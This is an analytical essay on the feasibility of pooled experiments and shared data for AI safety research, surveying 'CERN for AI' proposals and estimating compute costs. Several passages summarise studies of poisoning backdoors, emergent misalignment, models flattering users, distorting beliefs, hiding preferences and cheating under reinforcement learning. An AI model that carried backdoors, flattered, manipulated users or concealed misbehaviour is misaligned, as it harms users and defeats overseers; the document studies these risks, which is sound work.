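# Large shared experiments and open data repositories for AI safety research: are they feasible?

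## What would be shared, and what safety research needs it for

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems fail or cause harm and how to prevent it. Companies do much of the work on the strongest systems, which they built and control, while universities and public institutes mostly study smaller ones. Some researchers and governments want to change this by copying particle physics and genomics, where countries and institutions pool money and machines, run experiments too large for any one of them, and publish the data. Whether this can work for AI safety depends on what people would share, since some safety experiments need only an internet connection and others need a supercomputer for weeks.

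### How a frontier model is made

The systems at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Each is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight, and training adjusts these weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run, alter and inspect the model.

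The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages. Developers first collect and clean text, images and other data, largely from the internet. In pre-training, they run this data through the network and adjust its weights when it makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but does not yet work well as an assistant. In post-training, developers shape the model's behaviour by training it further on chosen examples (fine-tuning) or by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones (reinforcement learning). They alternate this training with evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do.

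When developers release a model, they add filters, tools and a chat window. Most leading companies keep the weights private and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. Another team can resume training from a checkpoint or see what the model was like at that point. A leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars in processing power (which researchers call "compute"), data and skilled labour.

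### Three forms of sharing

A shared facility is a laboratory or computing centre that several countries or institutions own and use together. Proposals for a "CERN for AI", named after the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, are for this kind of facility. Isambard, a machine at the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, is a small example of shared use, though not of shared ownership. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) had access to it for *Alignment Pretraining*, a study that trained language models from scratch at about 20,000 GPU-hours per run (a GPU-hour is one AI chip used for one hour). A shared facility costs far more than any other form of sharing, and its members must agree on who gets computing time. Secrecy was not much of a problem in the Bristol case, because the team published its models and data, but it would be a much bigger one if a company had to put its own model weights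 on the machine.

In a coordinated experiment, several teams carry out the same protocol separately and compare results. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites something close to this, a joint testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes. Such work doesn't require building a laboratory, and each team can in principle keep its models private and share only its scores. But each team has to trust that the others followed the protocol and reported all their results, including the awkward ones.

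A repository is a maintained store of data, models or records, public or controlled, with rules for deposit and use. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) shows how one can reduce the training an experiment needs. The team studied backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger phrase sets off. For part of the work, they loaded a half-trained checkpoint of Pythia, a family of openly published models, and trained it for another 100 steps on text that included poisoned examples, so they didn't need a full training run for every variation. Storage costs little compared with a supercomputer. However, users have to trust records that strangers made, and depositors must decide what to keep secret before they add anything to an open repository, because nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded.

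### What each kind of experiment requires

Safety experiments differ in how much of the model the experimenter must control and in whether a small, cheap model can stand in for a frontier one.

In the least demanding kind of safety research, researchers question a finished model and score its answers, which anyone with an account can do. *aiXamine* (2026) reports such tests on several families of models. Scores rose almost in line with size up to about 4 billion parameters (roughly, weights). Beyond that, post-training mattered more than size, and models built on the same base but post-trained differently often diverged more than models from unrelated developers. A small model can therefore show how one post-training recipe behaves, but it is a poor guide to a frontier model post-trained with a different recipe, so researchers have to question the frontier model itself.

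Further training of an existing model requires more access, though not always to the weights. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned models to write insecure computer code and found that they then behaved badly on questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. One of the models was OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose weights are secret but which customers could pay to fine-tune. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and extended it to 12 open-weight models, with two runs for each. Only two of the 12, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, showed the effect in both runs. A laboratory whose largest model had 120 billion parameters would not have seen the effect in both runs of any model, and might well have dismissed it as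 noise.

The evidence against using small models is mixed. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports emergent misalignment in the full, mini and nano versions of the models tested, but suggests that susceptibility depends on size. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, a separate group found no emergent misalignment in a 32-billion-parameter model trained on insecure code, but a rate of about 42% in a model of the same family and size trained on medical data. The size at which emergent misalignment appears seems to depend on the training data, so researchers can't know in advance whether a model is too small to show it.

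Work on a model's internals does need the weights, unless the developer offers structured access, which lets outsiders study a model in set ways without receiving the weights. Researchers record the numbers a network computes as it processes text and look for patterns that accompany a behaviour. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Giordani and colleagues (2025) found that the internal activity of misaligned models lay close to a single direction already present in the base model. When a model's weights are unavailable, researchers usually study a small open-weight model instead, but it can be a poor substitute. Arturi and colleagues (2025) traced harmful fine-tuning to a common set of directions in the weights, but they studied only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, a size at which Schreiber and Goldstein saw no consistent emergent misalignment.

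Some questions require training models from scratch and varying something between them. Tice and colleagues tested whether training on a lot of text about badly behaved AI systems makes a model behave worse. They compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in what their training text contained about AI, and gave each model thousands of scenarios in which it chose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one.

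| Training text | Misaligned choices, before post-training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% |
| About 1% added text on AI behaving badly | 51% |
| About 1% added text on AI behaving well | 9% |

These figures are for the scenarios that the added documents were based on. On scenarios not used to write the documents, the good examples still helped (6% against 40%), while the bad ones made no difference. The difference made by good examples also persisted after post-training. But models this small cannot use tools or reason over long documents, so the team could measure only which option a model picks. An experiment of this size cannot show whether a frontier model trained on the same documents would act on such a preference or hide it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a later study that also trained models from scratch, has the same limitation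 because its models had only 1.7 and 3 billion parameters.

Results from small models sometimes hold for larger ones. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and included a few poisoned documents meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 of these documents were enough to plant the backdoor and 100 were too few, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A team that tested only the 600-million-parameter model would have found the right number for the 13-billion-parameter one. Frontier models are much larger still, so the experiment covers only the lower part of the range of model sizes.

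The remaining kind of experiment observes real use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, for signs that the assistant was distorting users' beliefs or making their decisions for them. The most common severe problem, distorted belief, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Users rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind more favourably than average. Experiments on a small model can't replace this kind of study, because it examines what people do with a product they use every day. The two lead authors worked at Anthropic, and the published paper contains no raw user data.

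Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, sorted published findings by type of risk and found that the risks don't all change in the same direction as models get larger. Larger models flatter their users more, their stated confidence matches their accuracy better, and their resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) follows no steady trend. The evidence is thin, because most of these comparisons cover two to five sizes within one model family.

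Canale also gives a mathematical reason to distrust extrapolation. Suppose that the effort needed to hold one risk at a fixed level grows with model size N as a power law, B(N) = aN^α. The total effort for several risks is then a sum of such terms, and those with the largest exponents make up a growing share of it as N increases. This makes the curve steepen. The overall exponent rises with ln N at a rate equal to the weighted variance of the separate exponents, which is never negative. A line fitted to small models will therefore underestimate the effort at large ones. In a toy simulation with invented parameters, such a fit gave an exponent of 0.91, while the fastest-growing of the corrected risks had an exponent of 1.15. The proof assumes that each exponent stays fixed, which would not hold if a model gained a new ability at a certain size.

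### The case for sharing, and the dual-use objection

One argument for shared experiments is that separate efforts waste resources. Schreiber and Goldstein list five other groups that had compared emergent misalignment across model sizes, none with enough models to establish a trend across families. A common plan might have settled the question sooner and for less money. Reuse already saves money when researchers have published what others need. Tice and colleagues avoided paying for one pre-training run by taking their ordinary-text model from a checkpoint published with *Deep Ignorance* (2025), an earlier study of filtered training data. They still could not afford to repeat their runs with different random starting points, so it is unclear how much of any difference between the four models is due to chance. They are a specialist group with supercomputer access, so most university departments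 will not get as far.

Checking is the stronger part, to my mind the strongest if one looks at what happened to the insecure-code result.

Betley and colleagues' best-known figure, a rate of about 20% misaligned answers, came from eight questions the team picked after seeing results. The rate was 6% on 48 preregistered questions. Schreiber and Goldstein could point this out and rerun the work with 240 prompts because the method was public and anyone could pay to use the model. Nobody outside Anthropic can check the Claude.ai study this way.

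It is hard to say how common such checks are. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked at ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack test of its main claim. The true rate is probably above zero, because the sample is tiny, one person did the coding, and a new paper can seldom cite a replication of itself. It is still far below what people expect for safety claims in aviation or medicine.

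Economists would expect too little of this work to be done without some common arrangement. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that a company bears the full cost of a safety measure while the benefit spreads to everyone, so each company and each country has a reason to wait for others to pay.

The first doubt about pooling is that the machines and data used for safety research also make AI more capable. Bucknall and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, which counts as safety research but also made models perform better. Governments may fear that joint work will advance the whole field or help a rival catch up. Blomquist and colleagues add that some safety measures require advanced capabilities, which makes safety and capabilities even harder to separate.

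Sharing data carries risk, as sharing machines does. A store of transcripts (full records of what a model was asked, what it wrote and what tools it used) helps researchers find faults, but it can also be used for distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

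Whether shared computing helps safety research depends largely on who controls its use. *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research* (Dina, 2026) reports a five-year pledge of computing through the chipmaker's cloud partners, though nothing has been agreed yet. Unless somebody checks what users run, those GPU-hours could just as easily train a better commercial model. Other projects are explicitly intended to advance AI capabilities. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes a planned European Future AI Lab, part of an effort to rely less on American and Chinese providers, with initial funding of over €1 billion and a start expected in the second quarter of 2027. Safety researchers might get time on its machines, but the lab is not being founded for them.

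The objection is weaker for some kinds of sharing than for others. Bucknall and colleagues judged that the most suitable areas for rivals to cooperate on were shared protocols and verification, meaning ways to check claims about an AI system or its use. A coordinated experiment mostly shares a protocol, while a shared facility also shares chips, engineering skill and experience with large training jobs, all of which would help a country that wanted to build its own frontier model.

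## Proposals for an international AI laboratory

People have called for a "CERN for AI" for almost ten years, but they disagree about what it should do. Some want a laboratory to work out how to make AI safe, while others want one to build its own frontier models, usually so that its members need not rely on American or Chinese companies. A proposal's purpose affects most of its other features, including who could join, what it would cost and whether outsiders could study the results.

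### From scientific progress to safety

In 2017 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made an early proposal in the *New York Times* for a public international AI effort modelled on CERN, perhaps with the goal of teaching machines to read. He was worried about slow progress, not danger. He argued that university laboratories were too small for the hardest problems and that companies had little reason to work on anything that would not make money soon. In 2018 European researchers founded CLAIRE, a confederation of AI laboratories, and asked for a central facility that would do for AI what CERN does for physics.

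Companies have since paid for machines that read far better than those of 2017, so Marcus's original reason for a public laboratory is weaker now. In 2023, he and Anka Reuel instead called in the *Economist* for an international agency for AI, a neutral non-profit that would work on both governance and technical safety.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed an "AI Safety Project", comparing it to CERN and to ITER, the international fusion reactor. The project would bring together leading researchers and engineers and give them computing power and access to advanced models, so that they could look for technical ways to reduce AI's risks. A separate "Frontier AI Collaborative", a partnership of governments and companies, would spread advanced AI to societies that might otherwise go without it, and perhaps develop some of its own. Most later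 proposals combined safety research and model-building in one institution.

A laboratory that studies models but doesn't build them depends on their developers for access. Ho and colleagues admit that their project could struggle to get adequate access, and that it may not be worth drawing safety researchers away from the frontier companies. These problems are connected because someone inside a company can often examine a model before its release, with access to its weights and training records. If the same person moved to a public laboratory and could only query the finished model, the world might learn less from their work.

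### Laboratories that would build models

An international laboratory could address the access problem by including the companies. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI and a co-author of the 2023 paper, suggested in 2024 that many countries and companies pool their resources in a single civilian project to develop advanced AI safely, securely and in the interest of the whole world. The project could have several sites. The companies would bring their models and staff, so safety researchers would work next to the people who train the systems. But the companies would have to share their most valuable property with competitors and foreign governments, and Brundage did not offer a costed plan for persuading them to do so.

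The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, has worked out a European version in much more detail. Its *Building CERN for AI*, published in early 2025, describes an institution with four kinds of work: basic research on how models work inside and how to make them reliable, scaling up promising approaches into advanced systems, applications to social problems, and hardware. The plan is meant to make Europe more competitive as well as to improve safety. CFG wants the institution to benefit Europe's economy and security from the start, and eventually to be able to advance the capabilities of the world's most advanced systems.

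CFG estimates that the institution would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. The EU, member countries and companies would provide most of the money, and the institution would earn some from licences and renting out its computers. The first members would be the countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, along with trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Governments would keep final control through a board of representatives, and two independent boards of experts would oversee the mission and the scaling and deployment of models. CFG favours setting up the institution as a Joint Undertaking, a type of partnership that EU treaty law already allows.

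Research would run on two tracks. On one, programme directors would have wide freedom to work with teams in universities and companies, as they do at ARPA, the American defence research agency. On the other, in-house teams would handle work that needs closer cooperation or tighter security. An earlier report by CFG recommended openness "where responsible" and security "where necessary", with one main site for staff and between one and five separate computing sites. Countries could join at different levels, so the membership could grow without every member getting the most sensitive technology. CFG wants to protect model weights, among other things, from theft, so an outside safety researcher could expect papers and some joint projects, but probably not a copy of the institution's best model.

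By November 2025 a larger group, including several people from Oxford, had made independence the main argument. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) is a memo addressed to "bridge powers", its term for mid-sized economies with substantial AI talent and resources. It argues that these countries are vulnerable whether or not they adopt American or Chinese systems. If they do, the supplier can cut them off, raise the price or copy their data. If they hold back, they fall behind in productivity, science and defence.

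Countries can save money by training a model together, because training costs the same however many of them use the result. The cost of running the model grows with the number of users, and each country can pay for its own. Abecassis and colleagues cite projections in which the cost of the leading training run rises from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the leading computing cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. They compare a partnership with buying access to closed models, adopting open ones and backing a national company, and conclude that only a partnership can stay near the frontier and protect sovereignty at an affordable cost. Members would govern the partnership together and have guaranteed access to its models.

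They name both CERN and Airbus as precedents. Airbus seems closer, because it is a European manufacturer that competes with an American company. They present safety mainly as a selling point. Hospitals, banks and other cautious customers want AI they can rely on, and they think bridge powers are well placed to supply it. Sales to these customers would pay for a good deal of work on reliability, but the partnership would have less reason to fund research that no customer would ask for, such as deliberately training a deceptive model to see whether auditors can catch it.

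A partnership of bridge powers leaves out the two countries with the most computing power. Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, has looked at how an international project could include the United States. Its paper *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) draws on the satellite consortium that the United States and its partners founded in 1964. Countries had votes in line with their investment, so the United States had the largest say, but the others still received a share of the control and the service. A similar arrangement might appeal to Washington more than equal votes for all members. William MacAskill, also at Forethought, has argued that an international project need only have a monopoly on the most dangerous kinds of advanced AI, such as systems able to automate AI research, and could leave others free to build useful kinds.

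### What governments have founded

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched an AI laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026). They will combine public computing capacity with private investment. The announcement calls the research "sovereign", meaning independent of foreign suppliers.

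Companies and other private partners have promised €800 million over five years, out of initial funding of more than €1 billion, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), which also describes the laboratory as non-profit. The remaining €200 million or so may be the value of the public computing time, but could also include cash. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) puts the amount of computing at 100 million GPU-hours a year, which is equal to about 11,400 chips running day and night. This figure needs confirmation because the source summarizes a FrenchWeb article that AI agents wrote and that no person read before publication.

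EFAI is much smaller than what CFG proposed. Its private funding is €160 million a year, while CFG asked for at least €10 billion a year from all sources. EFAI's entire initial budget would not pay for one leading training run in 2028 at the price Abecassis and colleagues cite. This may explain why the laboratory is pursuing new kinds of AI instead of scaling up the current kind. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*, reported plans for a non-profit European frontier laboratory whose early priorities included reinforcement learning, AI agents, physical AI such as robots, and world models, which predict how their surroundings will change. The planners also hoped to attract top researchers and help them start companies.

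None of those priorities is a safety programme, although researchers could study safety within each of them. CFG supported the European plan as a way to develop more reliable models, so some work on reliability is likely. But a laboratory short of money will tend to spend what it has on its announced priorities. It is also unclear what it would publish. Le Fil IA describes the laboratory as open, but that could mean publishing papers without letting outsiders run the models.

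EFAI also seems to have been delayed. CFG noted that France, Germany and the Commission had planned to launch a European Frontier AI Initiative in the first quarter of 2026, and this appears to be an earlier name for EFAI. In February 2026, Bertuzzi found that the initiative's funding, location and leadership were still undecided. If it is the same project, it launched at least eight months late, and the laboratory will begin work more than a year after the original launch date.

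The Commission's second, smaller project, the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), is a "virtual institute" that links existing research centres and has no central laboratory. *EU launches EUR 107m resource for AI Science in Europe* (EUbusiness, 2025) describes the pilot, and *EU launches €107M RAISE virtual institute to accelerate AI-driven science* (Gülen, 2025) mentions a further €600 million for access to AI gigafactories, the very large computing centres the EU is planning. Much of RAISE is about using AI in other sciences.

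In November 2026 a consortium called the European Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence (ELAI), led by the University of Copenhagen, won the European Commission's competition to run a pilot institute for AI research. Nauka w Polsce's *Instytut IDEAS współtworzy superlaboratorium AI z najlepszymi ośrodkami w Europie* (2026) lists its topics as efficiency, safety and security. ELAI has 33 partner institutions and 21 supporting ones in 17 countries, including Japan and Canada, and is due to start on 1 January 2027 with €17 million for five years. Divided equally, that is about €100,000 a year for each partner, enough for a researcher or two but not for large experiments. ELAI's value will lie more in getting good groups to work on the same questions, which could make it a good host for coordinated experiments.

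LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, is closer to the original idea of a laboratory for safety, though no government owns it. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who signed both the 2023 paper and the bridge-power blueprint, founded it in 2025 with about $30 million from donors. Its main project is a "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own, and that could check whether actions proposed by other AI systems are dangerous. LawZero could start quickly because it needed no treaty and had one research programme from the beginning. However, its budget is too small to train models close to the size of frontier models.

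| Project | Main purpose | Members | Money | Openness and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Project (Ho and colleagues) | Safety research | Researchers from many countries | No figure | Needs access to companies' models, so companies would probably keep the weights |
| Brundage's coalition | Safe development of advanced AI | Countries and companies | No figure | Joint project would presumably hold the weights |
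| European "CERN for AI" (CFG) | Trustworthy AI and European competitiveness | EU and EEA, then partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada | €30–35 billion over three years | Open where responsible; institution protects its weights |
| Bridge-power partnership (Abecassis and colleagues) | Independence from American and Chinese AI | Mid-sized economies | Tens of billions of dollars for infrastructure | Guaranteed access for members |
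| EFAI | Sovereign European AI research | Seven countries and the Commission | Over €1 billion at the start | Described as open; policy on weights unclear |
| ELAI, within RAISE | AI research, including safety | 33 partner institutions | €17 million over five years | Network of institutions; policy on weights unclear |
| LawZero | Safety research | One non-profit organisation | About $30 million at the start | Organisation keeps its own models |

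### Would a joint laboratory trail the companies?

The usual objection is that a public laboratory would always be behind, and the blueprint's own figures show a large gap in computing power. In October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of about 1,079,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip, while China had 231,000 and the other six members of the G7 together had 79,000. The United States therefore had almost 14 times as much computing power as those six countries combined.

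Abecassis and colleagues reply that partners need not match American spending. The EU is planning five gigafactories with more than 100,000 chips each, and the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral came fairly close to the frontier with much less money than the leaders. Talent matters too, and 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that figure includes people born elsewhere who now work for American companies, and a partnership would have to persuade them to leave. On the group's numbers, reaching the frontier once looks possible. The group concedes that keeping up as the frontier moves would probably take significantly more investment, which makes staying there look unlikely.

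Being somewhat behind matters much less for safety research than for sovereignty. Most experiments on further training and on models' internals can use a large model that is several months old, and researchers can already download such models. Abecassis and colleagues put open models more than six months behind closed ones in one passage and about three months behind, for certain capabilities, in another. With either delay, a safety laboratory could save billions by studying open-weight models and training its own only when an experiment requires control over the training data.

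Open models may not stay available, which is the best answer to the objection that researchers can already study them. Abecassis and colleagues expect governments to press companies not to release weights once the models could help someone build weapons. A public laboratory with its own strong model would then be one of the few places where independent researchers could still examine one. This argument only works if the laboratory gives them access, and a government that fears the spread of weights would also fear that this access could spread them.

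### Would it make the race worse?

A laboratory that tries to build frontier systems also becomes another competitor, and competition gives every developer a reason to shorten its safety testing. This objection applies to the plans of CFG and the bridge-power group, because both want to build systems that rival the leading ones. It applies much less to the AI Safety Project, which would not develop models to sell.

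Brundage's plan is a partial answer, because there would be fewer competitors if the leading companies joined. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Forethought leaned against merging Western projects. A single project could reduce rivalry between Western companies, but it might also alarm China into moving faster, and it would give a small group a great deal of power. Ho and colleagues raise the more hopeful possibility, which they call speculative, that countries might accept common safety rules in return for a share in jointly developed AI. The project would have to be good enough to be worth joining, and most current plans do not include the countries whose acceptance of the rules matters most.

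A laboratory probably cannot be both hopelessly behind and a serious addition to the race. With its present budget, EFAI is unlikely to pressure the leading companies into cutting corners. But it could still speed them up by discovering and publishing a better architecture, which the companies with the most chips would be the first to use on a large scale.

### Is research what an international body should do?

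Some critics would put the effort into inspection and enforcement instead, because a laboratory that discovers how to make a model safer cannot oblige anyone to use the method. Ho and colleagues proposed the AI Safety Project themselves, but their analysis gives this view some support. They judged which activities would help with each goal that international bodies might serve. For safe development, they gave a clear yes to setting standards and helping developers meet them, but only a "maybe" to joint safety research, which would help only if it sped up progress or spread its results more widely. For easing tension between states, they judged that monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips would help, but that safety research would not.

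But inspectors need to know what to look for. Ho and colleagues warn that AI changes so fast that standards may not keep up, and that experts have little research on advanced systems on which to base a consensus. Somebody has to develop tests that a model cannot pass by hiding bad behaviour, and a shared laboratory could do this for every inspectorate. This is a good argument for a small institution devoted to testing and verification, but a much weaker one for an institution that spends €30 billion, most of it on competing with American companies.

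### Does the comparison with CERN hold?

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, has called for a CERN for AI, and the Commission has also compared its AI gigafactories to CERN. However, CERN's members jointly own machines that physicists cannot find elsewhere and agree on a research programme for them, while a computing centre mostly gives many separate users time on chips that companies can also buy.

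CFG made a similar complaint about the EU's AI Factories, an earlier set of computing centres for start-ups and universities. The maximum investment in computing for each is €400 million, which CFG estimated would buy about 5,000 of the best chips when OpenAI was building clusters of more than 100,000. The programme also had no targeted research strategy, and its designers had not planned its governance for increasingly capable and autonomous systems. The gigafactories would deal with the shortage of chips, but their users would still need a common research question.

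Defenders of a looser network can say that it starts sooner and leaves good teams where they are. ELAI grew out of years of cooperation in ELLIS, a network of European AI researchers, and nobody had to move to Copenhagen. EFAI is more like CERN in that countries are creating one laboratory together, but private partners are to supply most of its money, whereas governments fund CERN. If those partners hope to profit from companies that come out of the research, they may want to use the results before they are published.

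## What large experiments cost and what public computing can cover

Whether a laboratory such as EFAI has enough computing power depends on what its researchers want to run. They can estimate the price of a training run beforehand from a few numbers, and use the same arithmetic to work out which safety experiments a public budget would cover.

### Pricing a training run

Training a language model takes about 6 FLOP (arithmetic operations) per parameter for each token of text, a token being a short word or part of a longer one. To predict the next token, the network does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to correct the weights takes about twice as much, another 4. So:

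training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The rule leaves out some of the computation for long documents. Some models use only part of the network for each token, and for those only the parameters in that part count.

The next step is to turn operations into money. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

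cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Nvidia's H100 chip, the usual reference point, has a peak of about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second. No chip sustains this rate, because it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or other chips. At 40% utilisation, meaning 40% of the peak, the chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and the example takes about 4.4 million GPU-hours. At the $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour that Denain and Wu assume, the run costs $6.6–13 million.

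The 100 million GPU-hours a year reported for EFAI would cover about 23 such runs, or 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP in total. Using all of its roughly 11,400 chips, the laboratory would finish one run in 16 days.

The number of runs depends heavily on utilisation. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for pre-training, not 40%, and at those rates the same run takes 5 to 12 million GPU-hours, so the yearly allotment covers about 8 to 20 runs. The type of chip can matter even more. *Compute for Good* (Bas and Acelas, 2024), a study of European supercomputers, cites Nvidia's figure that its GB200 system trains language models up to four times as fast as the H100. That is the manufacturer's best case, but it means that it is hard to tell how much computing a promise of GPU-hours provides unless the promise names the chip. Price matters only to laboratories that have to rent computing.

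### How far away the frontier is

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power used in AI, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, making it the largest training run whose size is publicly known. At the rate in the worked example, repeating it would take about 350 million GPU-hours, which would cost between $520 million and $1 billion to rent. This would use three and a half years of EFAI's allotment.

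By then, frontier training runs would have used more computing power. Epoch AI finds that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so on that trend the largest runs a year later would have used about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, equal to 17 years of the allotment. This extrapolation is hard to check because developers now publish so little about their training runs.

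Costs rise more slowly than computing power because newer chips do more work per dollar. A chart by Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's data, shows that the most expensive training run cost roughly ten times as much in July 2026 as GPT-4's did in 2023, adjusted for inflation, so the cost about doubled each year. The projections that Abecassis and colleagues cite imply growth of about 2.4 times a year. From the same starting point in 2025, yearly doubling would put the cost at $4 billion in 2028, compared with $6.6 billion in those projections. A public laboratory could not afford either amount every year, so the difference hardly matters for planning.

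*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), a study by researchers at Epoch AI and Stanford, forecast that the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. That forecast has held up quite well. The estimate for Grok 4 is already close to a billion dollars at the higher rental price, although the study counted hardware wear and electricity instead of rent.

### A price ladder for safety experiments

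Most safety experiments cost far less than this. The table shows estimates for several kinds at $1.50–3.00 per GPU-hour. The estimate for small models trained from scratch uses the 20,000 GPU-hours per run that Tice and colleagues reported, and the others apply the formula to experiments of a plausible size. Answering questions takes only 2 FLOP per parameter per token because the weights aren't updated, but it uses less of the chips' capacity, so the estimates for the two evaluations assume 10% utilisation.

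| Experiment | GPU-hours | Cost of chips | How many fit in 100 million GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 short questions to a 70-billion-parameter model | 4 | $6–12 | Millions |
| 500 long agent tasks, ten attempts each, a million tokens per attempt, same model | 1,900 | $3,000–6,000 | About 50,000 |
| 24 fine-tuning runs on that model, 10 million tokens each | 70 | $100–200 | More than a million |
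| Four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch | 80,000 | $120,000–240,000 | 1,250 |
| The same four models, five repeats of each | 400,000 | $600,000–1.2 million | 250 |
| Four 70-billion-parameter models from scratch on 15 trillion tokens each | 17.5 million | $26–53 million | 5 |
| One run the size of Grok 4 | 350 million | $0.5–1 billion | None |
| Four runs of that size | 1.4 billion | $2–4 billion | None |

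Fine-tuning costs more in practice than its very low calculated price, partly because the model has to fit into the chips' memory. The largest model that Schreiber and Goldstein tested has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 1.3 trillion bytes at the usual two bytes each. An H100 chip holds 80 billion bytes, so the weights alone fill 17 chips, and training all of them takes several times as many. A team has to rent all of these chips even if the training lasts only an hour, and keep renting them while someone fixes the software. The actual cost may be ten or even a hundred times the calculated one, but it would still be small compared with the cost of training a model from scratch.

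Agent tasks can also be surprisingly expensive to run. A model working for hours with tools can produce a million tokens in one attempt, and researchers need many attempts to find a behaviour that appears once in a thousand. Evaluating rare behaviours can easily cost more than a fine-tuning study. If the model is closed, researchers pay the developer's price per token instead of the price of the chips.

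Costs rise most steeply between small models and the frontier. Comparing four 6.9-billion-parameter models costs about as much as employing a couple of researchers for a year. The same comparison at the scale of Grok 4 costs more than ten thousand times as much. A modest public laboratory can pay for a lot of useful work between these scales that a university cannot. For example, it could compare four 70-billion-parameter models, each ten times as large as those of Tice and colleagues. These larger models could probably use tools, which theirs could not.

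### Why the final run is only part of the bill

The simplest extra cost is repeating an experiment to see how much of its result is due to chance. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, chance is unlikely to explain the large effect of good examples, but the small effect of bad examples might well not appear in a second pair of models. Five repeats of each model would help settle this, but would cost five times as much.

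Developers also spend heavily on runs that nobody outside the company sees. They test ideas on small models, generate training data and abandon models that disappoint. OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that only about 10% of that went to final training runs. For two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12% and 23%. By these ratios, a company's whole research programme costs four to ten times as much as the final runs.

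It would be wrong to multiply the cost of every safety experiment by ten, though. A company explores because it wants the best model it can get, while a safety team can use a published recipe and often needs only several ordinary models that differ in one respect. Denain and Wu wondered whether companies behind the frontier also save money by copying what already works. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea and Z.ai's does not, but three companies are too few to settle the question. A safety team would still have failed runs, and a first attempt at a new model size often fails.

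Reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently. Most of the time is spent generating the model's own attempts at tasks, and producing text one token at a time leaves much of a chip idle. Denain and Wu put utilisation for this work at 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix, so the figure is uncertain. At 10%, a given number of operations takes four times as many GPU-hours as in the worked example. The extra GPU-hours matter for safety research because researchers suspect that reinforcement learning teaches models to cheat on tasks or hide what they are doing, and they cannot study that without running reinforcement learning themselves.

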